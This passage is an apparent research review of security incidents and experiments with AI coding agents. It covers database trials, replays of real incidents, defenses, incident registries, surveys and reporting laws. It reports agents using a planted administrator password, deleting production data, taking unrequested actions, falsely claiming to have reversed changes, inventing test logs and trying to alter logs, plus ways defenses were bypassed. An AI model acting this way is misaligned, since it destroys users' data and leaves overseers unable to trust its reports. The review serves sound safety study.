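No agent changed anything in 612 trials of a task that announced a code freeze. This is limited evidence that agents respect a freeze, because the user asked only for a count of canceled orders, which required no changes. Replit's agent, by contrast, was building an application when it deleted a database during a freeze.

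The agents' own reports were a poor guide to what needed restoring. In at least 20% of the trials where damage occurred, the agent left no usable account of it, mostly because it reached its 15-turn limit before writing one. Kaya and colleagues recommend comparing the database with an earlier state of it instead.

### The planted administrator password

An agent at PocketOS searched for a stronger credential when its own didn't work. To see whether other agents would do the same, Kaya and colleagues put an administrator's name and password in a table of application settings. The task they wrote was to delete an unused table in staging, which the agent's restricted account couldn't do.

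No agent found the password in the 288 trials of that task. In 127 of them, the agent instead guessed the names of other accounts, such as "admin" or "root", but the database refused every attempt.

The password also appeared in other tasks. Across all 4,032 trials with least privilege, agents saw it in 106 and used it in 24. Qwen3.5-9B saw it in 70 trials and used it in 20, while Gemma-4-12B saw it in 34 and used it in four. The other two main models rarely saw it and never used it.

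Agents used the password in only 0.6% of all trials, mostly because they rarely came across it. When they did, they used it almost a quarter of the time. In 18 of the 24 trials where an agent used it, the agent did so to change a table's structure, which the user had requested but the restricted account couldn't do. Two of the other six trials ended in permanent loss.

### Limits of the database study

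The models had between 4 and 35 billion parameters, and all ran in compressed form on one laptop. Kaya and colleagues did not test the much larger models behind commercial coding agents. The small models failed most ordinary tasks on Kafka, MongoDB and Valkey, so the results on those systems are weak evidence of how a skilled agent would behave.

The figures also depend on the researchers' decision to clear MySQL's log of changes before each trial. On a real server, that log might have allowed a recovery. The 432 trials per database repeat only 36 task versions, and repeated runs nearly always ended the same way, so small differences in the table could be due to chance. The team makes a database tool and disclosed this as a possible conflict of interest.

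The researchers registered seven hypotheses before the experiment, with a rule for judging each, and four did not meet their rule. For example, they expected the same scripted mistake to have different results on different databases, but only 1 of 21 mistakes did. Two of the other three met theirs largely because of how the researchers had set up the conditions. The third, that attempted damage varies more between databases than between models, lost support when they corrected gaps in their measure and left out harmless tasks. The original plan did not include the count of stolen passwords.

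### Replays of real incidents

In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested larger models on situations taken from news reports and company post-mortems. Their system, ROGUE-AI, rebuilt 96 reported incidents in 108 versions that ran offline with invented data. Each version contained the cause named in the report, and nearly all had a control that was identical except that it lacked that cause.

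In the Replit case, for example, the agent has to fix a search function during a code freeze. According to a file in the project, the tests use the same database as the live site, and running them recreates a table. An agent that runs the tests to check its repair wipes 1,206 live records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. Agents wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions.

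The five models tested were DeepSeek V4 Flash, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. They caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions, compared with at most 1% of control sessions. This is good evidence that the reported causes can produce the harm, although it can't prove what happened inside each company.

In the main runs by Wang and colleagues, at least one of the five models caused harm in 57 of the 108 versions, or 53%. They say they reproduced the harm in 89% of the versions, counting later attempts with older or weaker models, more turns or added product details.

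Differences between the incidents explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between the models explained only 2%. In the database study, the model mattered about as much as the database, but the two studies varied different things. When the situations range from a shared test database to a malicious email tool, the situation will naturally explain most of the results. On a subset of 63 versions, a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the five other models.

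Much of this harm would have occurred even with protection against prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm in 138 sessions with untrusted instructions, but it caused harm in 26% of sessions with no attacker. In those cases, the agent usually did what the user wanted but overlooked a hazard.

The researchers also ran ten of the versions in two commercial products, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, both without approval prompts. Each product caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions, always in the same incident, in which the agent copies placeholders for photos stored in iCloud and then deletes the originals. In the Replit version, both asked for permission first.

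### Warnings, rules and approval steps

Wang and colleagues then took the versions in which each model had caused the most harm and added different texts. Without any addition, the models caused harm in 85% to 98% of these sessions:

| Change | Sessions with harm, range across models |
|---|---|
| Note that doesn't mention the hazard | 83–98% |
| Existing rule repeated in the user's message | 67–80% |
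| Note that states the hazard | 58–82% |
| Note that states the hazard and its consequence | 2.5–62% |

The last kind of note contained a warning, for example that the tests would delete the production database. The note appeared after every tool result, so the agent had just read it when it chose its next step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 benefited most, with harm in 1 of 40 sessions.

Such a warning requires someone to know about the hazard beforehand. Some tools could produce it automatically. For example, a test program could report which database it is about to erase. But a company that already knows its tests can erase the production database would do better to separate the tests from it.

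A rule against messaging other agents also failed in a replay based on the Hugging Face incident. Agents that lacked a key for their task could reach a message board that nobody had told them to use. With the rule in their instructions, 39 of the 50 agents without a key still posted there. No agent obtained a key this way, because none of the agents that held the keys opened the board.

The researchers also tested defenses proposed in the incident reports or adopted by the companies involved. In some cases they then changed the situation to try to get around the defense. The totals below combine the five models:

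| Defense | Sessions with harm | Sessions with harm after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 | 6 of 15 |
| Checks on tools, such as allowlists and spending limits | 26 of 730 | 98 of 352 |
| Approval by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 |

Each defense ran on a different set of incidents, so the rows aren't a fair ranking. The tool checks mostly failed when they looked only at the form of an action. For example, one check blocked web addresses that a site had listed as off-limits, but agents could fetch the same data from an unlisted address.

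A tool's author can alter it after the user has approved it. In tests of this attack, 15 of 16 sessions caused harm when the system recognized the tool by name, and none of the 16 did when it compared a hash of the tool's description at every use. Pinning a package to a hash applies the same idea.

The perfect score for approval is probably optimistic, because the simulated user approved only actions that the task called for and, unlike real users, never got tired.

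### Unrequested actions on harmless tasks

Two related studies measured how often coding agents do more than the user asked when there is no attacker and the task can be finished safely. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing junk and an old settings file with the only copy of the production passwords. Several agents deleted the settings file.

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made about 7,500 runs of 500 such scenarios, using Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands with six models. They first used 76 scenarios in Claude Code to test the effect of a paragraph in the prompt stating what the agent was allowed to do. Claude Code running GLM-4.6 never overstepped with the paragraph, but did so in 17.1% of runs without it. Removing the paragraph raised the rate by 12 and 17 percentage points for two other models.

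*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that the agent recognizes a sentence stating its limits rather than working out those limits from the task. The result fits that explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that agents respect clear limits and misjudge vague ones. The effect shrank to 2.6 points in a larger set of scenarios where the researchers also varied other features. Stating the limits takes almost no effort and sometimes helps a lot, but it isn't reliable enough to depend on.

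The program that ran the model made a large difference. OpenHands, which tends to ask before continuing, went too far in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for the other three programs. The same research group got the opposite result in a second study, although this one seems to strongly support approval steps.

Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SNARE*, ran the four programs with five models, 10,000 times in total, and counted unrequested actions in 19.5% of runs. OpenHands was now the worst. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which both studies tested, show the reversal:

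| Program | *Overeager Coding Agents* | *SNARE* |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 19.6% |
| Codex | 5.4% | 11.2% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 11.0% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 42.8% |

Much of the change probably comes from the scoring. The first study looked for particular harmful actions, while the second also counted any file added or removed without a request. A temporary file that the user wouldn't have minded could count against the agent. The second study also favored scenarios that had already caused trouble, and added pressure such as a claim that a demonstration was five minutes away. Its rates therefore don't estimate how often agents go too far in ordinary work.

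In the second study, the program accounted for 56% of the variation and the model for 21%, with the rest depending on the combination of the two. Together, the studies are decent evidence that the program matters, but they don't establish which program is safest. They also can't isolate the effect of asking for approval, because the programs differ in many other ways.

### The cost of tight limits

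A common objection to strict limits on agents is that they remove the time savings companies use agents for. The evidence supports this objection more for some limits than for others.

In the replays, GPT-5.6 Luna finished 7 of 27 tasks (26%) when the simulated user had to confirm actions, compared with 94 of 234 (40%) without a defense. The sample is small and the two groups covered different incidents, so it is uncertain how much confirmation reduced task completion. Tracking where data came from let most tasks finish. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, OpenHands completed the most tasks, 74.8% against 69.9% to 73.5% for the others, so taking fewer unrequested actions didn't have to mean completing fewer tasks.

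In the database study, least privilege had little effect on how often agents completed simple jobs, such as marking an order as shipped. Their success rate fell by nine percentage points on Cassandra, less on the other databases, and hardly at all on PostgreSQL and MySQL. But the restricted account couldn't change a table's structure, which some legitimate tasks require. Agents used the stolen password most often on those tasks. A company that restricts its agents therefore needs another way to make such changes, for example by having a person run them or by granting a permission that expires after the task.

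Backups don't restrict what the agent can do, though the company has to pay for storage and the time to test recovery. It could then require approval only for actions that a backup can't reverse, such as sending a payment or publishing a file.

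## Incident records, surveys and reporting

Nobody knows how often AI agents cause security incidents. Calculating a rate requires both the number of incidents and the number of tasks agents carried out, and companies rarely publish either. OpenAI could estimate how often GPT-5.6 Sol took destructive actions only because it had records of its own staff's sessions. Public collections of incidents show what kinds of failure occur, but they can't be used to calculate a rate.

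### The Agent Incident Registry

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogs 487 events involving agents and other autonomous systems that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of sources, including security advisories, company disclosures, research papers and press reports, and found 602 candidates before merging duplicates. Each record links to a source and includes a supporting quotation.

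The researchers found realized harm in 184 records, or 38%. That share depends mostly on how the events became public:

| How the event became public | Records | With realized harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Disclosed weakness | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |

People usually report a failure because it did harm, whereas researchers usually disclose a weakness so that the developer can fix it before it does any. The overall share of records that involve harm can therefore change without agents becoming more or less dangerous. It would have fallen from 38% to 27% if researchers had disclosed another 199 weaknesses, again with two cases of harm, and would rise to 89% if all disclosed weaknesses and demonstrations were left out.

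The share also depends on which systems and sources the researchers include. The 184 harmful records include 43 about physical machines that don't use generative AI. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action, 24% involved harm. Excluding the records from one security research website raises this to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

Comparisons between kinds of agent have the same problem. Among those 336 records, 54% of those about fully autonomous systems involved harm, compared with 8% of those about systems that ask for approval. But 23 of the 25 records about approval-based systems were disclosed weaknesses or demonstrations, which almost never involve harm. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full catalog for such differences, the shares were 45% for autonomous systems and 41% for approval-based ones. Approval may still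 prevent a lot of damage, but the registry can't show this, because companies seldom announce that a safeguard worked. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources contain no information about how any safeguard performed.

Each event or campaign gets one record, however many people it affected, so a worm that infects a thousand packages can count the same as one deleted database. The researchers searched in English, so they probably missed events elsewhere. They disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives them a conflict of interest in deciding what to include.

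The registry is more useful for choosing what to test. InjecAgent, a public set of 1,054 test cases, covers only attacks through text that an agent reads. An agent could pass all of them and still delete a database by mistake. The 92 failures that involved no attacker are a good reason to test for such mistakes too, as the replays of real incidents did.

### Two studies of coding agents

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, started with 16,586 issues that users had posted on GitHub about 13 AI models and coding tools, including Claude Code. Three language models voted on which issues were relevant, leaving 789, and human reviewers confirmed 547 of those as safety failures during ordinary work. That is about 3% of the original issues, but it isn't a failure rate, because people open issues to report problems or request features and don't open one each time a tool works.

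*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 reports of agents misusing files. ("YOLO mode" is slang for running an agent without approval prompts.) Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 describe a demonstrated attack, and 83 describe weaknesses with no demonstrated impact. The study's figures on impact cover only the 207 reports in the first two groups.

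| | Al Hasan and Biswas | Zhong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source | GitHub issues | GitHub issues (205 of 290), social media, forums, blogs and a vulnerability database |
| Selection | Safety failures of any kind in ordinary use | Files that agents overwrote, deleted or leaked |
| Damage | 60% high or critical | 40% not fully recoverable |
| False statements to the user | Up to 35% | 11% |

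The two collections probably overlap, since both include GitHub issues about the same tools, so adding their totals would count some failures twice.

Al Hasan and Biswas rated the severity of failures from 1 to 5. They gave 176 failures a 4 (high) and 150 a 5 (critical), which they define as immediate, irreversible harm. The failures rated 5 involved very different losses. In one, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code. In another, an agent set up an expensive cloud database for 35 megabytes of data, and the developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30.

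More than 65% of the failures happened while an agent was fixing bugs or setting up software. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that letting an agent change a codebase makes a serious failure more likely. This is plausible, but the share may also be high because developers use agents more often for those tasks. The researchers acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that they can't estimate the risk of each task.

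Zhong and colleagues found that, among the reports with enough information about recovery, 23% described a total loss of the affected data and 17% a partial loss. In another 29%, users could recover the data with considerable effort, and in 31% they could do so easily, for example from a version saved in git. Permanent loss is probably less common than these figures suggest, because people who quickly restore a file have little reason to report it.

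Both studies found that agents often misinformed users about what had happened. In one of Al Hasan and Biswas's cases, a developer told an agent to add code to a live service without changing any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the service failed to start. The agent then wrongly claimed to have reversed the change. The researchers labelled 86 unsupported claims like this one "deception". They also found 53 cases of invented evidence, such as fake test logs, and 50 in which an agent presented flawed work with unjustified confidence. These add up to 189, or 35% of the failures, but some failures may have more than one label.

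Zhong and colleagues' figure of 11% is lower partly because they separately counted agents that carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Those agents accounted for 68% of the reports in which the agent's reaction was known. In the remaining 21%, the agent recognized the harm and apologized. Neither study can establish whether a model intended to mislead anyone, and Al Hasan and Biswas say that "deception" refers only to what the agent wrote.

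To give users a more reliable account, Zhong and colleagues built a file system that shows what each command did to the user's files and holds the changes until the user accepts them. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In eight, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, but the user could still reject them. Rejecting changes can't help once an agent has sent out a password, so the system also asks for permission before an agent opens sensitive files.

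### Surveys and vendor counts

Surveys suggest that incidents are very common. In January 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit industry group, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals, and 65% reported at least one incident related to AI agents in the previous year (*82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments*, 2026). Data exposure was the most common consequence (61%), followed by operational disruption (43%) and financial loss (35%).

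The same group had found a much lower figure a few months earlier. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that 47% of 445 respondents had a security incident involving an agent in the past year. That is 18 percentage points lower, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about seven points between random samples of these sizes.

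Some of the gap may be real, because companies were adopting agents quickly. But the wording probably contributed. If an agent crashes and delays a monthly report, an employee could reasonably call that an agent-related incident, but few would call it a security incident. Later accounts dropped this distinction. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms* described the 65% as firms where agents had caused cybersecurity incidents. *65 Percent of Enterprises Have Already Experienced AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026), from the survey's sponsor, Token Security, also called them security incidents.

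Self-selection can also raise the numbers. Both surveys were online, and someone who has just dealt with an agent incident has more reason to complete a questionnaire about agents. No respondent in the January survey said there had been no material business impact, which is suspicious because real incidents usually include many minor ones. Either people forgot those or the questions didn't capture them. The surveys may also undercount incidents. In the January survey, 82% said their organization had discovered agents it didn't know about, and people can't report incidents they never noticed.

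Even if the 65% figure were accurate, it wouldn't show how risky an agent is, because a company with one incident in ten million tasks would count the same as one with an incident every day.

Token Security paid for the January survey and Zenity for the earlier one, and each helped write the questions. Both sell security products for agents, so they benefit if the problem looks widespread. Zenity's chief executive, Ben Kliger, described agents exceeding their permissions as "routine for 9 in 10 organizations", although only 53% of respondents said it had happened at theirs. He seems to have counted everyone except the 8% who said it never happens.

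Counts of public cases can have the same bias. Cyera, for example, also sells products for securing agents. Its *Agent-Inflicted Damage* examined more than 7,200 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026 and identified 344 verified cases relevant to businesses, 188 of them without an outside attacker. The 188 are about twice the 92 in the Agent Incident Registry, so the two teams must have used different definitions or sources.

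A vendor's warning can become an entry in an official database. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news about AI incidents and hazards. OECD's *Rubrik Research Warns of Security Gaps* (2026) is an entry about a forecast from the security company Rubrik. According to the entry's AI-generated explanation, the article reported no actual harm. Counting the monitor's entries as incidents would include that forecast.

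### What an incident report should record

Better reports would make these collections more useful. For *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues consulted 23 experts on what a report of a security incident involving an AI agent should contain.

An ordinary security report typically describes an attacker, the flaw they exploited and the affected system. A report on a simpler AI system may need only one input and the bad output it produced. But an agent's failure can develop over hundreds of steps, each of which may be permitted, and the text that misled the agent may disappear when the session ends.

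At PocketOS, for example, a record of Railway's API requests could show that someone used a valid token to delete a volume. It wouldn't show that the agent was supposed to be working in staging, or that it had found the token in an unrelated file. Pustozerova and colleagues want reports to include that kind of information:

| What to record | What it can help explain |
|---|---|
| Messages, the model's written reasoning and the outside data it read | Whether hidden instructions misled the agent |
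| Everything written to the agent's memory | Whether someone planted false information in an earlier session |
| How freely the agent was allowed to act, and how freely it did act | Whether a person approved the action |
| Available tools, and each tool call with its input and result | Whether the tool, the agent's choice or the input was at fault |
| The agent's identity, its tokens and who gave it the task | Whose permissions it used |
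| Other agents involved and their messages | How a bad instruction spread |

They ask for both the intended and the actual level of autonomy because the two can differ. At Amazon, a report based only on company policy would not have shown that engineers had reportedly let Kiro skip the usual approval.

Detailed records can contain passwords, personal data and trade secrets, so a thief who steals the logs may not need to attack anything else. Recording an identifier for each token would be safer than recording the token itself. A compromised agent may also alter its logs, as some of OpenAI's test agents tried to do during the Hugging Face attack, so the logs have to be stored where the agent can't change them.

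Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish the evidence a company keeps from what it publishes. They suggest that public reports use fixed categories instead of a written account, which can reveal confidential details. But broad categories hide the sequence of events, which is often what other companies need to learn from. Their list of items is preliminary, and they haven't settled which should be mandatory.

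### Reporting duties in the EU and California

Laws written for AI require reports of only a few such incidents. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026 and requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. High-risk uses include hiring and critical infrastructure, so an ordinary coding agent is usually not covered. The EU has postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, so it is unclear how many providers Article 73 covers in practice before then.

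As Pustozerova and colleagues point out, a security breach alone does not trigger the duty to report. A hijacked agent or stolen key must be reported only if it leads to harm such as death, serious property damage or major disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. This second duty is more relevant to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

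The AI Act also requires companies to keep logs from high-risk systems for at least six months, but it doesn't specify that the logs include tool calls, changes to memory or delegation between agents. Six months may be too short if an attacker plants false information gradually. The logging rules are among the postponed requirements.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

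Older data protection laws cover more of the cases in this report because they apply whether or not AI was involved. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organization must generally report a breach of personal data to the regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The GDPR also covers accidental loss, so it could apply if an agent deleted customer records. California's narrower breach law covers personal information that an unauthorized person has acquired.

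| Category | Laws on AI | Data protection laws |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned software | Rarely, unless it causes serious harm | If personal data is exposed |
| Stolen or misused access | Rarely, unless it causes serious harm | If personal data is exposed |
| Agents that exceed their instructions | If they cause serious harm, or in some cases of deception | If personal data is exposed or, in the EU, lost |

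The AI laws also require reports to a government office but not to the owner of a system that an agent has entered, so the owner could still wait weeks for a warning, as Australia's government did after the Medicare breach.

### Official guidance for operators

In May 2026, six national cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five countries, published joint guidance on preventing incidents. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes it as the alliance's first cyber security guidance specifically on AI agents. The 30-page guidance covers both organizations that build agents and those that use them.

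According to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, the agencies' voluntary guidance recommends building in security controls from the outset and starting with lower-risk tasks. For example, an online shop could first let an agent summarize bug reports with no access to passwords, then let it repair a test copy of the site, and give it access to the live site only after testing approvals and backups. This takes longer than connecting the agent to everything at once, but early mistakes do less damage.

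CIO Dive reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked the public how to measure and improve the security of agents. In February 2026 the center started a program to develop standards. The program will address identity, security and how agents work with other systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). Neither step gave operators a list of controls to adopt, but a common standard for identity could help services tell an agent's requests from its user's, so that a company could give the agent narrower permissions.
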